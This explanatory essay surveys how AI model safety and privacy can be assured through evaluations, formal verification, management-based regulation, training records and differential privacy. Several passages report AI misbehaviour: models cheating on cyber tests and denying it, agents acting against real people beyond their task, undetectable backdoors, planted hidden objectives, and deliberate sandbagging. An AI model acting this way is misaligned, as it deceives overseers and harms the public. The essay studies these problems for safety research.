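Most of the evidence about the largest models comes from evaluations. Before release, developers and outside testers, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), set a model tasks that would reveal dangerous abilities and try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

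All five models cheated, which proves that each of them can, without any assumption about sampling. The test does not show how often they cheat in ordinary use. A clean result is never as conclusive, because if none of the models had cheated, AISI would have learned only that its tasks had not brought out the behaviour. A developer can also hide a backdoor that such tests are very unlikely to trigger.

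Evaluations can also reveal behaviour that the testers were not looking for. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access, and a few of them took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. No one had predicted this behaviour from a training guarantee. The incident also shows that a model can affect the public while it is being tested, before its release.

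In October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) added in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Tests that wait for a finished model will miss some of them. Outside testers also need access to the model. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models.

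### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues consider evaluations inadequate for the most dangerous systems and want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee. They compare AI to bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the specification would rule out sequences useful for producing pathogens, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

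The proposal does not depend on how the AI was trained. The system can remain a black box as long as the verifier approves it or checks each output before it takes effect. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary test suites are at levels 1 and 2. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher, where testers at least know how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not covered.

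In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. A defence of the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls these two the most substantive critiques.

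The original paper anticipates the point about world models. It replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can dispute them. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − e)^n. For 1,000 steps, that is 99 per cent if e is 0.00001 but only 37 per cent if e is 0.001. The formula is correct, but it does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because the guarantee is only as good as the estimate of e, which has to come from evidence about the world. For the DNA machine, that estimate would depend on how well biologists can predict disease from structure.

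The paper also argues that an AI able to carry out complex plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be so, but human experts cannot audit a world model encoded in an AI's weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the specialist labour of verification, and events have supported this expectation. In the 2026 competition, second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. However, the problems concerned the inputs and outputs of fairly small networks and involved no world model of the kind the proposal requires.

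### When the inputs change

People will use a deployed model on inputs unlike those in any test. Supporters of training guarantees can point out that differential privacy avoids this problem because its proof covers every possible prompt. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that inputs will shift, partly because powerful AI creates new situations. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and a million incident-free miles recorded before that change would then be weaker evidence of safety.

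Those who favour judging the finished model reply that they can keep checking it after release. If a developer checks a random sample of 30,000 real conversations and finds no failure, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 0.01 per cent for the inputs that people send. Repeating the check every week shows whether the rate is changing. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitors that watch for signs that the world model is wrong and hand control to a simpler backup system, since some systems, such as a car's controller on a motorway, can't simply be switched off. Approval could also expire after a fixed period unless the system passes verification again, so that each guarantee only has to cover that period.

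Monitoring narrows the gap most for failures that are frequent, recognisable and small enough to survive. It helps much less against a single disaster, because a sample of past conversations reveals a failure only after it has happened. It also requires the developer to be running the model, since people who download the weights can use them where nobody is watching. The models available to download are not far behind the best. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them.

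## The case for regulating how developers manage risk

Monitoring a model after release works only while the developer keeps doing it, and neither a test result nor a proof obliges the developer to continue. Supporters of a third position therefore want the law to regulate the developer's conduct. They argue that regulators often cannot say how to build a safe AI system, and cannot measure whether a finished one is safe enough. In such cases, they think the law should require developers to look for risks, control them and show outsiders how they do so.

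### Means, results and management

Regulators of food and chemicals faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. A technology-based rule prescribes the means, such as a certain filter that every factory must install. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires planning. The firm must study its own hazards, choose its own controls, and usually document both, but the regulator dictates neither the technique nor the result.

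US meat and poultry plants have worked under a management-based rule since the late 1990s. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has left the plant. The Department of Agriculture therefore required plants to adopt HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A plant lists what could go wrong at each stage of production and finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, checks whether the limit is met, and records how it responded to any failure. Plants do not need advance approval for their plans, though inspectors can later find a plan inadequate.

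According to Coglianese and Lazer, the type of rule that suits an industry depends on how easily the regulator can measure the results that matter, how similar the firms are to one another, and how little they change over time.

| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are similar and change slowly | Prescribe means or set performance | Prescribe means |
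| Firms vary or change quickly | Set performance | Require management |

The case for requiring firms to manage their own risks is that they know more about those risks than regulators do. A plant's managers know which machine tends to fail and what a repair would cost, while an inspector may not. But knowing about a hazard doesn't give managers a reason to fix it, so regulators also have to decide how much to enforce. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out their plans, on the theory that firms will act once they see the savings. The food rules require both planning and action, because investigators can seldom trace contamination to one plant, so a careless plant may never pay for the illness it causes. AI developers are probably more like the food plants, since much of the harm from a misused model falls on people who are not their customers.

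### A tool with too many uses

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) place general-purpose AI among the cases where the other two types of rule both fail. They compare a large language model to a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades. A regulator that prescribed means would have to specify acceptable designs, data and training methods for a product whose uses surprise even its developers.

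A simple rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written to prevent. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum discuss a ban on using race as a variable. A model could still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban might stop its developer from finding and correcting the problem.

Performance rules fail for a different reason. If a restaurant uses a language model to take orders, a regulator could set a maximum rate of wrong orders. But if the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and the limit on wrong orders would not cover it. A general standard such as "safe" would cover both uses but give an inspector nothing to measure. Coglianese asks in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?"

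This argument is stronger against rules that prescribe means than against performance rules. No set of tests can cover every use of a general-purpose model, but a regulator could still set a limit for one severe and well-defined harm, such as giving usable instructions for making a pathogen. Coglianese and Crum would hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same test as any other brakes, and they accept that a rule might require chatbots to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. They conclude that risk management has to deal with the many risks that such rules leave out.

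They also consider disclosure and liability. Developers can tune a model to score well on whichever tests they must publish, and most consumers cannot interpret the technical results. Liability applies only after someone is harmed, and the victim may struggle to show whether the developer, the data supplier, a firm that adapted the model or the user was at fault.

### What a developer would have to do

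Under the scheme Coglianese and Crum propose, a developer would document what its system is for and how people currently use it, and identify the ways it could fail or cause harm. It would then adopt procedures against those harms, such as red-teaming during training, and give users a way to report problems. It would revise the model or the procedures in response to those reports, then repeat the process. Government inspectors or private auditors would examine the records, and a regulator that learned of a dangerous defect could order an emergency audit. The developer of a system with a bad record would face stricter duties, possibly including official approval of its management plan.

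Coglianese and Crum cite a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 as an example of what such regulation might catch. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software never determined what she was or whether their paths would cross. The human monitor was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether that would have saved her, but management rules target gaps in what a company has thought to test.

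### Regulating the company

Such a law must also define whom it covers. Several proposals would cover any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation, often 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think this measure is already failing. Training OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, almost certainly took less computation than the threshold, yet the model outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, partly by doing more computation when it answered a question. They would rather cover companies, and their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

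Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the risk lies outside any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also own a powerful AI agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weak model that has it, which could be dangerous together. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety depends on the systems and processes around it. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

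Regulating the developer also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on all the systems it is training, storing or running, and separately report any decision likely to increase capability substantially.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose which duties a covered company should have. The possibilities range from publishing its test results to oversight as close as a nuclear power station's. A law could therefore cover large companies and still set performance limits for their models. But management duties fit the approach well, because many of the risks it is meant to address come from how a company runs itself.

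A company might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers. The AI Security Institute's finding that some open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks strengthens this objection. A spending threshold covers the developers of such models only if they spend enough and the regulator has authority over them.

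### Two meanings of "process"

People describe both differential privacy and management duties as assurances about process, but "process" means something different in each case. *The Anonymization Debate Should Be About Risk, Not Perfection*, an opinion article on data sharing in Communications of the ACM, recommends focusing on process instead of "the unattainable goal of guaranteed safety". The process it recommends is a set of sensible precautions. In differential privacy, the process is an algorithm, and the guarantee is a theorem about that algorithm.

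A theorem about a training algorithm gives a numerical bound, such as VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 for each training sequence, and a single counterexample would refute it. A developer describing its risk management might claim that it spent three months red-teaming a model, recorded the results and appointed a chief risk officer. All of that could be true even if the model later caused enormous harm, because the claim doesn't limit how likely or severe the harm can be.

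Post-processing immunity keeps a DP guarantee valid whatever customers do with the model, but later changes can undo the benefits of good risk management done before release. The developer could dismiss its monitoring team a month after release, or a customer could connect the model to a payment system that the risk plan didn't cover. Management duties therefore have to continue for as long as the system is in use.

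Claims about risk management also don't add up the way epsilons do. Even if the developer has a careful risk assessment for each of Ball and Ramakrishnan's two models, no calculation gives their combined risk.

A duty to manage risk can cover far more than privacy. A risk plan can address fraud, sabotage or stolen weights, and the developer can extend it to harms that nobody noticed before release.

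DP also depends on management, since someone has to carry out the algorithm correctly and keep the original records secure. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, warns of "privacy hazards", the common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. A documented procedure for avoiding them is evidence that the privacy theorem applies to a particular training run.

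### Compliance on paper

Critics of management-based rules doubt that firms will look hard for problems that are expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose planning has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a safety measure that would cost the firm $2 million and benefit only the public, and the regulator would enforce that measure. The average value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not plan. A large enough fine can force it to produce a plan, but the firm does best with a plan that omits the $2 million measure.

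A rule meant to use a firm's superior knowledge therefore depends on what the firm chooses to reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar danger in any law that applies only to developers whose models show dangerous properties, because those developers would have a reason not to look for them. Basing coverage on a spending threshold removes that reason, but a developer may still prefer not to find a problem that would delay a release.

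The early record of the food rules gives critics some support. US officials inspected fish processors once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of these visits the line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Meat plants had inspectors present all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth (under 1 per cent of the total) and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis, on which the rest of the method depends, was incomplete.

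Supporters reply that firms break every type of rule, and that what matters is whether harm falls. The evidence on this from food, chemicals and pollution is mostly encouraging but hard to interpret. Supporters also have remedies for dishonest records, including penalties for falsified data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement. The Department of Agriculture combines its management rule with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, which it checks by sampling. An AI regulator could likewise test finished models itself to check whether a developer's account is accurate.

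The small number of frontier AI developers should make them easier to inspect than food producers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten frontier developers in the United States, whereas one of the chemical safety rules covers more than 25,000 sites. An agency could read every developer's plan closely and approve it in advance, as Canada does for fish processors.

Expertise is the harder problem, because the people best able to judge a developer's plan often work for developers. Coglianese and Crum want regulators to have enough money and skilled staff to keep up, and Coglianese concedes in The Regulatory Review that without rigorous oversight the duties could become rote paperwork. Private auditors would add expertise, but they have a reason to be lenient if the firm they audit chooses and pays them. The regulator then has to check the auditors too.

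### How much management is enough

Critics also object that management rules leave nobody sure what the law requires. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast the principle that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure with the specific rule that developers must evaluate them for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Management rules can resemble either. Massachusetts asks chemical users for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to reduce toxic substances, a standard that two inspectors could easily interpret differently. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from start-up to equipment inspections. More detail makes a rule easier to enforce but removes some of the flexibility that justified it. The US Food and Drug Administration compromises by pairing general duties with detailed, non-binding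 guidance. A firm may depart from the guidance if it can show that its own method is equally safe, although firms may come to treat the guidance as law.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raises the more basic objection that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, even though three US states have enacted laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. ARI also says in *The Path* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this.

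Supporters of management regulation can answer that the retreats show voluntary commitments are weak, and that a legal duty would be harder to abandon. They have no easy answer to the problem of enforcing adequacy, because a regulator must decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a given plan keeps risk below that level. Regulators turn to management rules largely because they cannot make such measurements.

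One proposal, published by Lawfare, would create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules legally bind all frontier developers. The organisation would enforce its rules directly, and developers could appeal to a supervising government agency and then to the federal courts. Critics of such bodies expect the industry to capture them or the bodies to stifle the industry. The proposal relies on the organisation's internal governance and the agency's supervision to prevent both.

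## What inspecting a finished model can and cannot establish

Keeping records of training takes developers time, and letting a regulator read them may expose trade secrets. Neither would be necessary if outsiders could learn everything they needed from the finished model. Inspecting the model is enough for some claims. For example, anyone can see that a model writes insecure code without knowing how its developer trained it. Other claims are about the training itself, such as the claim that the developer never used a certain patient's record, or has since removed its influence.

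### Whether a model has forgotten a record

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If a developer has already trained a model on the data, deleting the data doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Removing that influence is called machine unlearning. The exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing parameters, and they count as successful if the result is close to a model that retraining could have produced.

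*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can pass this test without being changed. Suppose a model has a single parameter w and is trained on numbers x with the loss (w − x)²/2. The gradient for one number is w − x, so the average gradient for a batch is w minus the batch's mean. A batch of 2 and 6 and a batch of 3 and 5 both have a mean of 4. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, either batch moves w to 2, and every later step is identical too. If the person who contributed the 6 asks for its removal, the developer can answer that training on 3 and 5 would have given exactly this model. By the approximate definition, the model has already forgotten the 6, even though the developer trained on it and has changed nothing since.

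Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder returns an identical spare lent by another friend and leaves the castle unchanged.

In a real network, two batches will rarely produce exactly the same update to every parameter, but two large batches from the same source will probably produce nearly the same one. If the gradients of single examples have total variance v, the average over a batch of b examples has variance v/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average lies further than t from the overall mean is at most v/(b·t²), which shrinks as b grows.

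The team tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they searched for batches without that image that would have had the same effect. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitutes produced parameters within about 0.000001 of the originals.

A training log does not solve the problem by itself. The log lists the batches and saved parameters so that a verifier can repeat each step. Computers round numbers differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. A dishonest developer could exploit that tolerance by writing substitute batches into the log instead of retraining. A stricter verifier might catch the substitutes found so far. The experiment that found them covered single steps of a small network, and its designers accept that their method may not defeat every checking scheme.

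"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms. A developer can claim to have run a certain unlearning procedure, and an auditor can try to check that claim, but no property of the weights shows that unlearning took place. The paper compares this to differential privacy, whose inventors also turned from judging a dataset to judging the algorithms that analyse it.

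The argument works best for records that resemble many others. If other people's data could have produced the same update, the model probably reveals little that is specific to the record, and Thudi and colleagues suggest that such a training run may leak less. The model may therefore pose little risk to the person who asked for erasure. But if the law or a contract forbade the developer to use the record, nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer complied.

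### Whether a model was trained on a document

Authors and newspapers that sue AI developers often need to show that a model was trained on their work. Membership inference attacks may provide evidence, because models tend to assign higher probability to text from their training data than to other text. To persuade a court, plaintiffs must also show that the attack rarely gives a positive result for a model that was not trained on the document.

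Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot measure this false-positive rate, which is the probability that the test would wrongly flag the document for a model trained on the same data without it. Outsiders do not know what else was in the data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and even if they did, retraining a large model many times would cost too much.

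Researchers have therefore tested their attacks on other documents they know were not in the training data, such as articles published after the developer had collected it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Suppose that models trained without document x have a loss of 0 on x half the time and a loss of 1 otherwise, while their loss on every comparison document is 1. An attack that treats a low loss as proof of training is wrong about x half the time, yet its false-positive rate on the comparison documents is zero.

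Newer articles mention newer events, so a membership inference attack may only be distinguishing old text from new. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these attacks also often flag unused records that resemble training records, so an accused developer can argue that a flagged record was only similar to its training data.

Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives doesn't solve this either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so the book could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the book's publication changed what other people wrote.

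*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison for one model, between a version trained with particular documents and a version trained without them. The Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo 2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, along with its training data and the order in which the data was used. The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source and difficulty and flipped a coin to choose one from each pair. They then repeated a late 50-billion-token stage of training with the chosen documents added to the data. The institute's own run, which was otherwise the same, provided the version trained without the added documents.

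Even with this nearly ideal comparison, the main test identified only 3.8 per cent of the documents the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A refined test with separate thresholds for each source reached 31.4 per cent. The experiment also measured something like the Harry Potter effect. Adding the new documents raised the probability the model gave to each token of unused arXiv papers by about 4.3 per cent on average. Being in the training data added only about 2.3 per cent more.

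Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. About 13 matched pairs gave the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The test also caught most papers once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. But these results depended on the institute's unusually full record of training, and anyone who has such a record can look the document up instead of running the test.

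Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. The owner of a web page can hide a canary in it, which is a random string used to test later whether a model has learned it. Suppose the owner draws the string at random from 1,000 candidates, and claims that the model was trained on it only if it is among the 10 candidates to which the model assigns the highest probability. If the model was not trained on the string, it is no more likely than any other candidate to be among those 10, so the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 per cent. The test needs only one finished model because the randomness comes from the owner's draw. A watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the wording of a text, works in a similar way.

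Canaries and watermarks help only owners who planned ahead. The third kind of evidence is a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces word for word from a short prompt. The chance of this happening is negligible unless the model was trained on the passage or a copy of it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect and tests it further. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, train a "student" model on the rest, and then ask the student for its favourite animal.

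In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before this training and 50.4 per cent afterwards, although the answers in its 10,000 training examples contained only numbers. The effect appeared when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they trained the whole network. When they tested the student without the standard instructions placed before each conversation, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9 per cent of its answers, so a tester who omitted those instructions could easily have missed the preference.

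*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student need not share initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture for subliminal learning to occur. Earlier experiments had suggested that they must start from the same initial weights, so the effect may be less confined than it first appeared. However, this evidence involves a preference for wolves, which is far from a dangerous goal.

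An auditor can therefore have a complete list of the training examples and still miss something important. Someone who read every number sequence would find nothing about wolves. The auditor would need to know which model wrote the sequences and what its instructions were, and neither the examples nor the student's weights record that.

### Behaviour that a trainer has hidden

Inspection is hardest when the developer wants to deceive the inspector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient test will find it.

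The theorem concerns a trainer who deliberately hides something. It gives no reason to think that accidental faults are equally well hidden. It also does not rule out removing behaviour that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares such removal to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The program receives only random-looking inputs, so an error planted at a particular x and y rarely has an effect. If the user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer is very unlikely to be wrong.

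Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to machine learning, but their proofs assume that the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern, such as a nearly linear function. Nobody knows of such a pattern that covers everything people ask a chatbot. Where the assumption holds, the cleaned-up output is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Again, the guarantee is about the cleaning procedure and does not establish whether the original model had a backdoor.

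Blind exercises show how well inspectors do in practice. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded in a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues.

Sheshadri and colleagues then ran such exercises on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. One of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent when it also had the best additional tool.

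Success rates varied widely around these averages. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Across all the tools, it averaged 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so an agent running on a current model may do better. But behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

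Inspectors can also wrongly flag harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Two were, and the other three were harmless, though some had odd behaviors meant to mislead the inspectors. The team classified one model correctly at first and two after being allowed to train the models further, while coin flips would have averaged 2.5.

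Removing the deception was easier than detecting it. A little training on correct answers restored the full performance of both deceptive models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often such inspections fail, because the study had so few models and only one team of inspectors.

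### Which claims need a record of training

Inspection can establish that a model contains something, such as a memorised patient record, regardless of what the developer recorded, but it can support a claim that something is absent only for the inputs that a proof or a fair sample covers.

A developer needs a record of training to show that it left out a document, carried out an unlearning procedure or knows which models generated its data. It also needs one to show that it trained with differential privacy, because the privacy parameter epsilon describes the training algorithm, not the weights. Outsiders must be able to check the record, perhaps with cryptographic proofs of training, since a developer willing to lie about a model could falsify it.

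Assurance that a model has no hidden behaviour requires both a trustworthy training record and tests of the finished model. The record can rule out a dishonest trainer, but honest training can still produce behaviour that nobody intended, and finding it requires testing the model. The record also helps to interpret a test that finds nothing. In *AuditBench*, the auditing agent's chance of finding a planted behaviour depended heavily on how the model had acquired it, and an inspector who sees only the finished model does not know how it was trained.

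## From a guarantee over all training runs to the risk of one model

A trustworthy training record can show that a developer ran DP-SGD with an epsilon of 2. A patient whose file was in the data may still ask how much the model now in use reveals about her. Epsilon does not measure this, because it is the same whether the noise in the actual run concealed her data well or badly. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that depend on what the run produced.

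### The privacy loss of one output

Suppose a town publishes a noisy count of residents with a rare disease, and an observer knows that nobody except perhaps Alice has it. The true count is 1 if Alice's record is in the data and 0 if it is not. The town adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 and publishes the result, y. The privacy loss of y is the logarithm of how many times as likely y is under a count of 1 as under a count of 0. The two bell curves have the same width, so most of the formula cancels:

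loss(y) = [y² − (y − 1)²] / (2 · 2²) = (2y − 1)/8.

At y = 0.5 the loss is zero and the observer learns nothing. At y = 5 it is about 1.1, which makes the output about three times as likely with Alice's record as without it. An observer who was 50 per cent sure that Alice has the disease would become about 75 per cent sure. At y = −3 the loss is negative, and the observer would become less suspicious even if Alice's record were in the data. In *The privacy loss random variable*, Desfontaines describes this quantity as the actual epsilon of a specific output. The definition also applies to a trained model, with the weights in place of y, though the probabilities are much harder to calculate.

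If Alice's record is in the data, y varies around 1 from run to run. The loss then also follows a bell curve, as Steinke (2022) proves in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. Here its mean is 1/8 and its standard deviation is 1/2. The loss exceeds 1 when y exceeds 4.5, which happens in about 4 per cent of runs.

### Why delta is not the chance of a bad run

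At epsilon = 1, this algorithm has a delta of about 0.7 per cent. Its output exceeds 4.5 with probability 0.0401 if Alice's record is present and 0.0122 if it is absent. The definition requires 0.0401 ≤ e · 0.0122 + delta. The first term on the right is 0.0332, so delta only has to cover the remaining 0.0068, rather than the full 0.0401.

Delta can also be read as a weighted count of bad runs. An output whose loss is above epsilon counts as 1 − e^(epsilon − loss) of a failure. At epsilon = 1, an output of 5 has a loss only slightly over the limit and counts as 0.12 of a failure, while an output of 9 counts as 0.68. The share of runs with a loss above 1 is therefore larger than delta, in this example by a factor of almost six.

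Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi point out in *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) that this misreading remains widespread. The smallest valid delta is only a lower bound on the worst-case chance that the loss exceeds epsilon. Delta still limits the chance of much larger losses. For example, the loss exceeds twice epsilon with probability at most delta/(1 − e^(−epsilon)). For Alice that limit is 1.1 per cent, and the true probability is below 0.01 per cent.

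Delta also limits the probability of an infinite loss, according to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022). The loss is infinite when the output could not have occurred without the person's record. Vadhan's description of delta as a limit on catastrophic failure is correct if "catastrophic" refers to an infinite loss.

### Guarantees for one person or one output

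Researchers have defined guarantees narrower than differential privacy by fixing the dataset and person, the output, or both:

| Guarantee | Dataset and person | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Any | All that could occur |
| Per-instance differential privacy | The actual ones | All that could occur |
| Ex post privacy | Any | The one that occurred |
| Ex post per-instance privacy | The actual ones | The one that occurred |

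*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) defines a version of differential privacy that requires the usual inequality to hold only for one dataset and one person. An algorithm with a worst-case epsilon of 10 might have an epsilon of 0.1 for the data at hand. For counts, the per-instance epsilon is no smaller than the worst-case one, because one person can change a count by 1 in any dataset. In linear regression it can be much smaller. A person is better protected if their data are not unusual and a model fitted without them would predict their outcome well.

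Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, also hold the output fixed. They measure the privacy loss that a particular person suffered from a particular release, which is what the patient wanted to know. But telling people this number can expose the data. Suppose Bob knows that he is not in the town's data. The town publishes y = 5.3 and tells Bob that his own loss is 0.7. If the true count is c, Bob's loss is |2y − 2c − 1|/8, so c must be either 2 or 7.6. A count must be a whole number, so Bob learns that it is 2, which the noise was supposed to hide.

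Wang therefore advises data holders to keep per-instance losses confidential, even from the people who contributed the data. Redberg and Wang found a way to publish some of this information safely by releasing a noisy function. Anyone can enter their own data and get an upper limit on their loss that holds with high probability. The method works for simple models such as logistic regression, but its proofs do not cover neural networks.

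Ex post privacy served a different purpose in *Accuracy First* (Ligett, Neel and colleagues, 2017), which considers a company that needs a certain accuracy and wants as much privacy as that allows. The company could repeat a private algorithm until the result is accurate enough. It can't know in advance how many rounds this will take, so the whole procedure has no fixed epsilon. But if each round has an epsilon of 0.1 and the company stops after seven, the privacy loss is at most 0.7. *Accuracy First* also describes a method that loses less privacy. The algorithm starts with a very noisy result and removes noise in steps, so that the earlier versions reveal nothing beyond what the last one does. The privacy loss then comes only from the last version and from checking the accuracy.

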